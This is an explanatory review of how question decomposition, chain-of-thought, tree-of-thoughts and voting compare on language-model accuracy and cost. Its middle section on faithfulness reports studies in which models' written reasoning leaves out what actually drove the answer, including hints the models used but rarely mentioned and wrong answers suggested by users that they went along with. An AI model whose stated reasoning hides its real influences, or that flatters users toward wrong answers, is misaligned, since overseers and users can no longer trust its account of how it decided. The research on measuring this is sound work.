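Subquestions often helped the smaller models a lot. They did little for GPT-5.1, a 2025 OpenAI model, and answering them separately lowered its accuracy on five of the six datasets. Madhwal and colleagues think the strongest models carry out the necessary steps without being shown them. The smaller models' gains may be partly due to differences between the prompts. The assistive prompt included worked examples, while the direct prompt had none and told models not to write out their reasoning.

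With a strong model, the decomposed answer is still useful as a check on the direct one. A model that knows the relevant facts should reach the same answer both ways, whereas its guesses are likely to differ. On MuSiQue, GPT-5.1's direct and assistive answers agreed for 65 per cent of questions. The published figures imply that its direct answer was right about 70 per cent of the time when the two agreed and about 25 per cent when they didn't.

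Madhwal and colleagues turned this into a rule of replying "I don't know" whenever the two answers differ in meaning. With GPT-5.1 on MuSiQue, 75 per cent of the answers withheld under this rule were wrong, and 59 per cent of all wrong answers were withheld. The F1 score, which combines these two rates, was 66 out of 100, compared with 38 for asking the model whether it was sure. AutoPRM also declines some problems, but it does so based on its candidates' scores.

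The rule misses any mistake that both routes make. This seems to be why asking GPT-5.1 "are you sure?" worked better on CRAG, another of the datasets, with an F1 of 66 against 53 for the rule. Withholding an answer if either method rejected it raised the F1 to 75.

Sampling the direct answer several times is another way to find guesses. In a comparison on three datasets, the disagreement rule beat sampling for three open models, but for Gemini 2.5 Pro sampling had the higher F1, 67 to 61. The comparison slightly favored sampling because the researchers chose its cut-off afterwards to give the best score. The assistive version of the rule used 5.6 times as many tokens as a direct answer, and sampling used 6.5 times as many.

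When the direct and assistive answers disagree, the disagreement alone doesn't show which to trust. When the direct and assistive answers of GPT-5.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro differed, both answers were wrong about 67 per cent of the time. Only the direct answer was right in about 17 per cent of cases, and only the assistive answer in about 16 per cent. Since the splits had passed a manual check, most of these errors must come from missing facts or from mistakes in answering. If a system writes its own subquestions and about one split in seven is invalid, as in the audit, some disagreements will come from the split and not from a gap in the model's knowledge.

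### Right answers from bad splits

A correct final answer is weak evidence that the subquestions were good. Khot and colleagues read ModularQA's reasoning for 28 questions it had answered correctly and found a valid chain in 93 per cent of them, or all but two. *Visual Question Decomposition on Multimodal Large Language Models* (2024) gives an example of a model that writes poor subquestions about an image but still answers the original question correctly.

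Models can also reach the right answer without being able to answer good subquestions. *Do Multi-Hop Question Answering Systems Know How to Answer the Single-Hop Sub-Questions?* (2020) describes a system that correctly answered "1999" to a question involving Guns N' Roses but couldn't answer the first of its two subquestions. It may have found the year by looking for text near the band's name. In *Understanding and Improving Zero-shot Multi-hop Reasoning in Generative Question Answering* (2022), models that got a subquestion wrong still got the whole question right between 4 and 75 per cent of the time, depending partly on which subquestion they got wrong.

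These models are old, but newer ones seem to do something similar, since only the direct answer was right in 17 per cent of disagreements. So a reader can't assume that sensible subquestions led to the correct answer below them.

### Whether the written reasoning produced the answer

Reasoning is faithful to the extent that it reflects how the model reached its answer. Suppose a model has to say whether The Shins formed before Paramore. It writes that The Shins formed in 1996 and Paramore in 2004, and answers yes. If it would have answered yes whatever dates it had written, the reasoning is accurate but unfaithful, and checking the dates doesn't show why the model gave that answer.

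Radhakrishnan, Nguyen and colleagues (2023), in *Question Decomposition Improves the Faithfulness of Model-Generated Reasoning*, tested whether subquestions make reasoning more faithful. They used a model built on the same base as Claude 1.3, an early Anthropic model, and compared three methods. One was ordinary chain-of-thought. In another, the model wrote subquestions and answered them in one pass, with the original question in view throughout. The third was factored answering:

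1. The model lists subquestions, some of which refer to the answers of others.
2. It answers those that refer to no others, each in a separate context without the original question.
3. It receives the answers and updates the list, filling in references and editing or removing subquestions.
4. These two stages repeat until the model signals that it has enough information.
5. A final prompt shows it the original question with all the subquestions and answers, and asks for a choice.

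The researchers wrote or edited the reasoning for 14 example questions and used the same questions in the prompts for all three methods. They tested the methods on 300 multiple-choice questions from each of four datasets: StrategyQA, the yes-or-no questions in HotpotQA, OpenBookQA (elementary science) and TruthfulQA (questions that people often get wrong because of misconceptions).

They measured faithfulness in three ways.

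**Truncating the reasoning.** This test measures how often the model still gives its original answer when its reasoning is cut off after each step. If the model settles on that answer early, it may not need the rest of the reasoning. These percentages are plotted as a curve, and the score is the area between the curve and a line at 100 per cent. A higher score means that the answer depends on more of the reasoning.

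**Corrupting the reasoning.** They had the model insert a mistake into one step and rewrite everything after it, then replaced the original reasoning with the corrupted text and asked for the answer again. They did this at three random points in each piece of reasoning and counted how often the answer changed.

Another check is to add a biasing cue to the prompt. In one version, the correct choice in every worked example was A, and the test used only questions whose correct answer was not A. In the other, the user suggested a wrong answer. If accuracy falls and the reasoning never mentions the cue, something other than the written reasoning has influenced the answer.

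| | Chain-of-thought | Subquestions in one pass | Factored answering |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy (per cent) | 86.0 | 85.6 | 81.8 |
| Truncation score | 10.8 | 11.7 | 20.5 |
| Answers changed by corruption (per cent) | 9.6 | 28.7 | 33.6 |
| Accuracy lost when every example's answer is A (points) | 1.2 | 2.8 | −2.1 |
| Accuracy lost when the user suggests a wrong answer (points) | 21.3 | 29.1 | 9.2 |

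Factored answering did best on every measure of faithfulness and worst on accuracy. It was still more accurate than answering immediately after seeing worked examples, which scored 79.7 per cent. The negative figure in the table is a small gain in accuracy, which Radhakrishnan and colleagues attribute to noise.

Answering each subquestion in a separate context explains much of the resistance to the user's suggestion. A solver given only "When was the band Paramore formed?" has no wrong suggestion to follow. The suggestion still has some effect because it is in the model's context when the model writes the subquestions and combines the answers.

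The results for subquestions in one pass are mixed. Corruption changed the answer three times as often as with chain-of-thought, but truncation made little difference, and the user's suggestion did more damage. Radhakrishnan and colleagues put the measures on a common scale, average them, and rank this method as more faithful than chain-of-thought. Someone mainly worried about models agreeing with users would rank chain-of-thought higher.

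Another test shows that a good score can mislead. Users described their views before asking about politics, philosophy or language technology. A model that ignored those views should disagree with the user about half the time. Factored answering disagreed 14.7 per cent of the time and chain-of-thought 4.7 per cent. The researchers don't count this difference as better faithfulness, because the model openly reasoned about what the user would want. Factored answering probably disagreed more often because its subquestions didn't convey the user's views to the solver.

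This is the same as the answerability test. Radhakrishnan and colleagues also saw the model write subquestions that made no sense without the original question, then repeat them unchanged after getting no answer. Sometimes the sub-answers supported more than one choice, and the model picked one without explaining why.

If a model detects an inserted mistake and works around it, its answer stays the same, and the corruption test wrongly counts this as ignoring the reasoning. A changed answer shows that the model used the text, but the text may omit other influences on the answer.

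### Results on newer models

Researchers have repeated several of these tests on newer models, mostly with chain-of-thought. According to *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), reasoning models are more faithful than others, but one study found that when these models relied on a hint, they mentioned doing so less than 20 per cent of the time. *Legibility is Not Interpretability* (2026) cites evidence that reasoning tends to be faithful when a model needs it to get the answer, and that models often keep writing long after they have reached an answer.

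*Measuring and curing reasoning rigidity* (2026) tests whether each step is necessary to the answer and whether any single step is enough to recover it. For OpenAI's o4-mini, between 74 and 88 per cent of steps were necessary on five of six tasks, and almost no step was enough alone. On medical questions, only 24 per cent were necessary. General-purpose models had far fewer necessary steps than models trained to reason with reinforcement learning.

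The effect of corruption also varies by task. In *Mechanistic Evidence for Faithfulness Decay in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026), it sharply reduced three small open models' confidence in their answers to GSM8K problems, but it increased the confidence of one of them, Gemma 2 9B, on a test of formal logic.

None of these results compares chain-of-thought with either answering subquestions in one pass or factored answering. Madhwal and colleagues ran factored answering on newer models but measured accuracy and agreement, not faithfulness. So the evidence that factored answering makes reasoning more faithful still comes only from one 2023 model and four multiple-choice tasks. Reasoning models may gain less from factored answering if they already depend more on what they write.

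It is also unclear whether factored answering has to reduce accuracy. Radhakrishnan and colleagues hoped that training models to answer through subquestions would shrink the accuracy loss, which was about four points. But training can also weaken the link between subquestions and answers, as it did for Liang and colleagues, whose model followed its subquestions less often after training.

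## How decomposition compares with chain-of-thought and tree-of-thoughts

The value of subquestions depends on how well the same model does without them. The simplest alternative is a chain of thought, either a single one or several with a vote on the answer (self-consistency). Another is tree-of-thoughts, which searches among possible next steps.

### The tree-of-thoughts procedure

Yao and colleagues introduced tree-of-thoughts in 2023, and their main example is the Game of 24. The player gets four numbers, such as 4, 9, 10 and 13, and has to make 24 from them by adding, subtracting, multiplying and dividing, using each number once. One solution is (13 − 9) × (10 − 4). Every solution takes three steps, and each step combines two of the remaining numbers. The search works like this:

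1. **Propose.** The model sees the remaining numbers and lists several possible next steps. For example, 13 − 9 = 4 leaves 4, 4 and 10, while 4 + 9 = 13 leaves 10, 13 and 13.
2. **Score.** With a second prompt, the model tries a few quick sums and judges whether the remaining numbers can still reach 24. It answers "sure", "maybe" or "impossible", and does this three times for each candidate.
3. **Select.** A program keeps the five candidates with the best scores.
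4. **Repeat.** The model proposes new steps from each of the five, until only one number is left.

This is a breadth-first search, in which several partial solutions advance together. For small crosswords, Yao and colleagues used a depth-first search, which follows one partial solution and backs up when it fails. The model fills in the most promising word and then checks the remaining clues. If it rates any of them as impossible to fill, the program returns to the previous grid and tries the next-best word. This search got 60 per cent of the words right, compared with 15.6 per cent for chain-of-thought. A version that could not back up got only 20 per cent, though it also had fewer steps.

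For the Game of 24, they used GPT-4 and 100 fairly hard puzzles:

| Method | Puzzles solved (per cent) |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 4 |
| Vote among 100 chains | 9 |
| At least one of 100 chains correct | 49 |
| Tree search, keeping 1 candidate per step | 45 |
| Tree search, keeping 5 candidates per step | 74 |

About 60 per cent of the chains had failed after the first step. For instance, a chain that begins with 4 + 9 leaves 10, 13 and 13, which can't make 24. GPT-4 rarely went back.

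The fairest comparison for tree search is the third row, the best of 100 chains, because a program can check whether an expression equals 24 and pick out a correct one. Yao and colleagues report costs of $0.74 a puzzle for tree search and $0.47 for 100 chains. These figures are not quite consistent, since the tree search read and wrote fewer tokens than the 100 chains and should have cost about $0.37 at the same prices. Even at $0.74, the same money would buy only about 57 more chains, which probably wouldn't raise the success rate from 49 to 74 per cent.

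This experiment is out of date because GPT-4, the strongest model available in May 2023, didn't reason at length before answering. A reasoning model can try a calculation, abandon it if it fails and start again within a single answer.

Even in 2023, tree search improved accuracy only slightly on easier questions. On 100 GSM8K problems, GPT-4 scored 86 per cent with chain-of-thought and 90 per cent with a simple tree search. On 100 StrategyQA questions, it scored 82 and 83 per cent. Differences this small could be due to chance, and Yao and colleagues point out that StrategyQA mostly tests factual knowledge.

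### More options or smaller steps

Tree-of-thoughts has the model consider several options at each step, whereas decomposition makes each step smaller. For the Tobias problem, a tree search might consider three first moves: adding the change to the price of the shoes, calculating the mowing money, or letting D stand for the number of driveways. All three can lead to the answer, so comparing them helps little. A model is more likely to go wrong by forgetting the change or the allowance, and subquestions about the total and the allowance at least draw attention to them.

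Useful subquestions are hard to write for the Game of 24. "Which two numbers should I combine first?" is nearly as hard as the whole puzzle, because the right choice depends on every later step. But a failed choice is often easy to recognize, and tree search relies on this.

Step size matters in both methods. Yao and colleagues advise making a thought small enough for the model to produce varied candidates and large enough for it to judge whether each is promising. A single token would be too small to judge, and a whole book would be too large to write coherently.

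Decomposition can also produce a tree, so it is easy to confuse with tree-of-thoughts. The system needs an answer from every branch in a tree of subquestions, but only one good branch in a tree-of-thoughts.

In their 2024 conference paper *Tree-of-Reasoning Question Decomposition for Complex Question Answering with Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zeng and colleagues build a tree of subquestions with two kinds of link. A "nest" link means that one question needs the answer to another, and a "branch" link means that several answers have to be combined. One of their examples asks who owns a radio station at which Scott Allen Miller has been both morning host and program director. The question about the owner has a nest link because it needs the name of the station. To find the station, the system uses a branch link. It looks for stations where Miller hosted the morning show and stations where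 he was program director, and takes the one on both lists.

A small model decides where to divide the question, and GPT-3.5 answers the parts from the bottom of the tree upwards. The percentages below are for GPT-3.5 without a search engine:

| Method | HotpotQA | MuSiQue |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought | 38.2 | 9.4 |
| Least-to-most | 34.2 | 11.6 |
| Self-ask | 34.4 | 11.2 |
| Tree of subquestions | 55.4 | 18.6 |

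The two simpler ways of splitting did worse than chain-of-thought on HotpotQA and only slightly better on MuSiQue, so the structure of the split seems to matter. But the tree method also had an advantage, because its model for dividing questions was trained on about 700 questions that people had annotated. The lenient scoring also favours methods that write more, because it counts an answer as correct if the right words appear anywhere in the output. With a search engine, the tree scored 61.2 per cent on HotpotQA, compared with 42.6 for least-to-most and 40.4 for self-ask.

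This system doesn't compare alternative routes to the same answer, but decomposition and search can work together, as they do in AutoPRM's beam search. ProbTree treats decomposition as one option among several. According to *Framework of Thoughts* (Fricke, Malberg and Groh, 2026), ProbTree answers a question from memory, from retrieved documents and from the answers to its subquestions. It then keeps the answer to which the model gives the highest probability, so a bad split doesn't necessarily lead to a wrong answer.

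### Counting the cost

These methods use very different amounts of computation. For the Tobias problem, the number of model calls would be:

| Method | Model calls |
|---|---|
| One chain of thought | 1 |
| Self-consistency with 10 chains | 10 |
| Five subquestions, each answered once | 6 |
| Five subquestions with beam search | 37 |
| Tree search over five steps | 90 |

The beam search in this table samples two answers from each partial solution and keeps the best two. It starts from a single empty solution, so it samples 2 answers to the first subquestion and 4 to each later subquestion, 18 in all. A verifier checks each answer, and one more model call generates the subquestions.

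The tree search proposes three candidates at a time, scores each three times and keeps two. In general, if a search has *T* steps, proposes *c* candidates per call, scores each *v* times and keeps *b*, the number of calls is

(1 + *cv*) × (1 + *b*(*T* − 1)).

For Tobias, this is 10 × 9 = 90. For the Game of 24, with eight proposals, three scores and five candidates kept, it is 25 × 11 = 275. *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) gets nearly the same total by counting about 70 nodes in the tree, with four calls for each.

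Calls also differ in length. Suppose the Tobias problem takes 80 tokens, a chain of thought takes 100, each subquestion takes 15 and each sub-answer takes 20. If every answering prompt repeats the problem and all the earlier subquestions and answers, the five-subquestion method reads 905 tokens and writes 175, for a total of 1,080. Ten chains of thought sampled from one prompt use the same total, because the model reads the problem once and writes 1,000 tokens. By this count, the five-subquestion method should have to outperform a vote among ten chains, not just a single chain.

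However, the result depends on the measure. If a written token costs four times as much as a read one, the same money buys fewer than four chains. If only the number of calls matters, the same budget allows six. Long worked examples in the prompts would also change the figures, because the model may have to read them six times with the subquestion method.

Running independent calls at the same time can reduce waiting time without reducing cost. When Fricke and colleagues did this for tree search on the Game of 24, the average time per puzzle fell from 782 to 31 seconds, but the cost stayed at 29.6 cents. Reusing stored results when a calculation came up again cut the cost to 16.1 cents. Self-consistency is the easiest method to run in parallel because no chain has to wait for another. Of the five subquestions about Tobias, only the first three can run together.

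### Comparisons at the same budget

In *Reasoning in Token Economies*, Wang, Jain and colleagues (2024) compared reasoning methods by accuracy and by the number of calls and tokens they used. They argue that many published gains come from using more computation than the baseline, and their tests mostly support this. Using GPT-3.5 and five datasets, they compared self-consistency with least-to-most prompting and with plan-and-solve, in which the model writes a plan before solving the problem. At the same number of tokens, self-consistency usually did best. The exception was HotpotQA, where plan-and-solve did best when combined with voting.

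Self-consistency samples each chain independently, so a mistake in one doesn't affect the others. If every solution uses the same list of subquestions, a bad split can affect them all. Debate also links its samples, because copies of a model read one another's answers before trying again. In Wang and colleagues' tests, the answers became less varied with each round of debate, and debate gained less from extra computation than independent chains did.

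Voting also has a limit. In a simplified case with one right and one wrong answer, more samples help only if the model is right more than half the time. If it is right less than half the time, more samples make the vote more likely to settle on the wrong answer. This helps explain why other methods stopped improving early on the Game of 24 with GPT-4, while tree-of-thoughts beat them by a wide margin, though it needed a lot of computation.

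With GPT-3.5, tree-of-thoughts did much worse than self-consistency on the same game. Yao and colleagues had found that tree-of-thoughts beat a single chain of thought with the same model, by 19 per cent to 3 per cent. But they didn't report a self-consistency result for GPT-3.5, and the two papers used different prompts.

Yao and colleagues also used different models to propose and score the steps. The search solved 64 per cent of the puzzles when GPT-4 proposed steps and GPT-3.5 scored them, but 31 per cent with the roles reversed. This suggests that the weaker model's main difficulty was in proposing good steps, since a search can't select a step that was never proposed.

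The most direct comparison of search with decomposition comes from a sorting task. Fricke and colleagues had GPT-3.5 sort 50 test lists of 128 digits each and counted the mistakes. In the tree search, the model made 20 attempts at sorting the whole list, and a program kept the best. The model then made 20 attempts to repair that one, and so on for four rounds.

The other method, Graph of Thoughts, split the list into eight lists of 16. The model sorted each short list five times, and a program kept the best version. The model then merged the lists in pairs, with ten attempts at each merge, until one list remained.

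| | Tree search | Split and merge |
|---|---|---|
| Mistakes per list | 18.4 | 12.7 |
| Cost per list (US cents) | 15.9 | 5.0 |
| Mistakes after tuning the settings | 18.2 | 12.1 |

Splitting made about 30 per cent fewer mistakes than the tree search at a third of the cost. The tree search made roughly 100 calls and splitting made 112, so most of the saving comes from shorter calls, since sorting 16 digits takes much less text than rewriting all 128. Trying 50 combinations of settings for each method, without raising the cost, barely changed the gap.

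Sorting is an especially good case for decomposition, though, because people chose the split and programmers have long known that merging sorted lists works. The experiment also had no chain-of-thought baseline.

### How length and training change the comparison

Decomposition should help most on long problems, where a single chain has more chances to go wrong. Chen and colleagues compared AutoPRM with self-consistency on problems of different lengths and found that AutoPRM's lead grew as the problems needed more reasoning and more subquestions. A likely reason is that AutoPRM can discard a bad answer to a subquestion before going on, while self-consistency finishes the chain containing the mistake and can only outvote it at the end. Some of the lead may also come from extra computation, since AutoPRM samples and checks several answers to every subquestion, and longer problems have more subquestions.

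Chen and colleagues' results without search are closer to an equal-cost comparison. All the models below are versions of LLaMA-2-7B that give one answer without search:

| Method | GSM8K | MATH |
|---|---|---|
| Chain-of-thought, trained on final answers | 45.4 | 5.1 |
| Chain-of-thought, trained on human step labels | 51.3 | 7.4 |
| AutoPRM | 52.8 | 10.4 |

On GSM8K, most of AutoPRM's 7.4-point lead over the first model could come from feedback on individual steps, because the second model scores nearly as high without subquestions. A result for the method from *Distilling Reasoning Capabilities into Smaller Language Models*, which splits questions but has no verifier, also suggests this. When Chen and colleagues retrained that method on their data, it scored 51.8 per cent on GSM8K, while chain-of-thought trained on final answers scored 51.9 per cent with a vote. The subquestions may matter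 more on MATH, where AutoPRM scores 3 points higher than the model with human step labels.

With enough training data, a model may not need written subquestions. Wei, Lawrie and colleagues (2023), in *When Do Decompositions Help for Machine Reading?*, tested this on HotpotQA and DROP, using the human-written decompositions from *Break It Down*. The model received the relevant passages, so it didn't have to search for facts.

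Splitting questions helped when there were few or no training examples. On HotpotQA, a model that answered the subquestions without task-specific training at first did better than one trained to answer the whole question directly. Direct answering overtook splitting after 100 to 250 training examples with UnifiedQA-v2, and after 250 to 1,000 with T5, which had less prior training in question answering.

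With all the training data, splitting questions never clearly improved accuracy and sometimes lowered it. Alpaca, a model with 7 billion parameters, answered 59.9 per cent of HotpotQA questions correctly without subquestions and 54.8 per cent when it answered subquestions one at a time. This was partly because, when the model answers in separate steps, the training signal from the final answer reaches only the last step, so the model doesn't learn to answer the earlier subquestions better.

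Wei and colleagues also read 50 wrong answers from the untrained splitting method. In 40 per cent, an early mistake led to the wrong final answer. One question was whether Deerhunter and Nine Lashes are both American Christian rock bands. The passage describes Deerhunter only as an American rock band, but the model answered yes to the subquestion about it, and so got the whole question wrong. Another 42 per cent were marked wrong because the dataset's answer was wrong or left out an acceptable alternative.

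These models learned to answer directly, but Liang and colleagues trained a model to split problems and solve them. Before that training, Qwen2.5-7B averaged 5.6 per cent on competition mathematics with chain-of-thought and 0.4 per cent with decomposition. After reinforcement learning for each method, it scored 8.2 per cent with chain-of-thought and 10.4 per cent with decomposition. Poor results with subquestions from a model that hasn't been trained to use them therefore don't show how well it could do after training.

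For the stronger Qwen3-4B, the fairest comparison is the longer run on hard problems, where both methods trained on 32 solutions per problem. Decomposition led by only 1.4 points, but the lead grew to 4.7 points (81.6 to 76.9 per cent) when the model had 32 attempts and needed only one to be correct. Decomposition seems to help more by producing different approaches than by making any one attempt reliable.

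Another of their experiments supports this explanation. They fixed the number of solutions at 1,024 per problem and varied how many decompositions these came from. Spreading the solutions across more decompositions increased the chance that at least one was correct. It also reduces the risk that every solution depends on the same bad split. But there must be a way to recognise the correct solution. A program can check answers to the Game of 24, and a proof checker can check formal proofs, but nothing comparable exists for most factual questions.

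Liang and colleagues also trained the model before reinforcement learning on 3,000 problems that a much larger model had solved with both methods. Decomposition then scored 53.5 per cent and chain-of-thought 52.2. The added training raised both scores by about 2 points and left the small gap between them almost unchanged.

### Models that already reason at length

A reasoning model may divide a problem by itself, so a decomposition prompt may add less. The broadest evidence on this comes from Madhwal and colleagues, who tested factual questions with checked subquestions. The table shows the average change in accuracy compared with answering the whole question directly, with their six datasets weighted equally.

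| Model | All subquestions in one call (points) | One call per subquestion (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Six open models, 7 to 72 billion parameters | +10 to +12 | +5 to +14 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | −3.0 | −3.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.6 | −3.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | +0.3 | −3.7 |

Madhwal and colleagues attribute the difference to scale. If size alone explained it, the gain should shrink gradually as models grow, but among the open models the gain from answering the subquestions in one call hardly changes between 7 and 72 billion parameters.

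Another explanation is that the direct prompt did not allow written reasoning. GPT-5.1 could still reason before replying because it ran at a medium reasoning setting. For a model without hidden reasoning, the table compares decomposition to answering without written reasoning, and a chain of thought might have produced much of the same gain.

The results are clearer with one call per subquestion, where the three strongest models each lost between 3 and 4 points on average. Hiding the original question from a strong model therefore lowers its score even when the split is good.

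Results on competition mathematics are similar. Liang and colleagues tested a range of general and reasoning models that had no special training in decomposition. Most were less likely to solve a problem within 32 attempts when they had to split it first.

*D-CORE* (2026), a paper on training reasoning models to use software tools, gives a more positive example. On one task, Qwen3-8B wrote 1,616 tokens of reasoning about the whole request. Given three subtasks in turn, it wrote 367, 185 and 247 tokens, 799 in total, and the combined result was correct. The paper acknowledges that such splitting doesn't always work, and one example can't show how often it does. But the example suggests that decomposition might save a reasoning model some tokens even where it doesn't improve accuracy.

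Long chains of reasoning may also benefit from fresh contexts. Open models solve an AIME problem less often when it follows unrelated problems in the same context. To find out why, Golikov and colleagues measured attention, which determines how much each earlier token influences the next one. While the models worked on the last of four problems, 10 to 16.5 per cent of their attention in the middle and later layers still went to the previous three.

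Splitting a problem into separate calls can remove this interference. The call that works out Tobias's shovelling money needs the figure of $110, but not the reasoning that produced it. Golikov and colleagues favour such resets, but warn that splitting a problem into very small parts would waste computation on repeated summaries.

Their experiment supports resets only indirectly, because they didn't test a model that clears its context between the steps of one solution. They also counted an answer as wrong if the model reached its 128,000-token limit, which is more likely when one prompt contains several problems.

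Madhwal and colleagues' finding that separate calls made strong models less accurate doesn't necessarily conflict with this. Their factual questions took only a few short steps, so there was little earlier reasoning to remove from the context, and each call left out the question's purpose. Fresh contexts are more promising when each part takes thousands of tokens and the next part needs only a short result.

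### Choosing between the methods

For a strong reasoning model and a problem that fits comfortably in one context, a single ordinary answer is the place to start. It takes one call, and based on the available tests, adding subquestions to the prompt is unlikely to improve accuracy. Splitting the problem can still be useful, for example to send parts to different tools or to check a doubtful answer with a second method.

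If there is enough compute for more attempts, the best way to use them depends on how easy it is to recognise a correct answer. When answers are short but nobody can check them, a vote among independent chains is easy to set up and hard to beat with the same compute. If a program can check the answers, variety matters more than agreement, so it makes sense to try several decompositions as well as several chains.

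The case for decomposition is strongest when the parts are clear in advance and each is much easier than the whole, as in sorting a long list. Decomposition also suits weaker models that have had little training on the task. If a few hundred training examples and the model's parameters are available, training the model to answer directly is worth trying before building a system around subquestions.

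Tree search suits a narrower set of problems, in which an early choice can make success impossible and the model can recognise a dead end more easily than it can avoid one. The model also has to propose the right step at least some of the time. Because a search can easily take a hundred calls or more, one could try a single chain first and search only when a check shows that the chain's answer is wrong.
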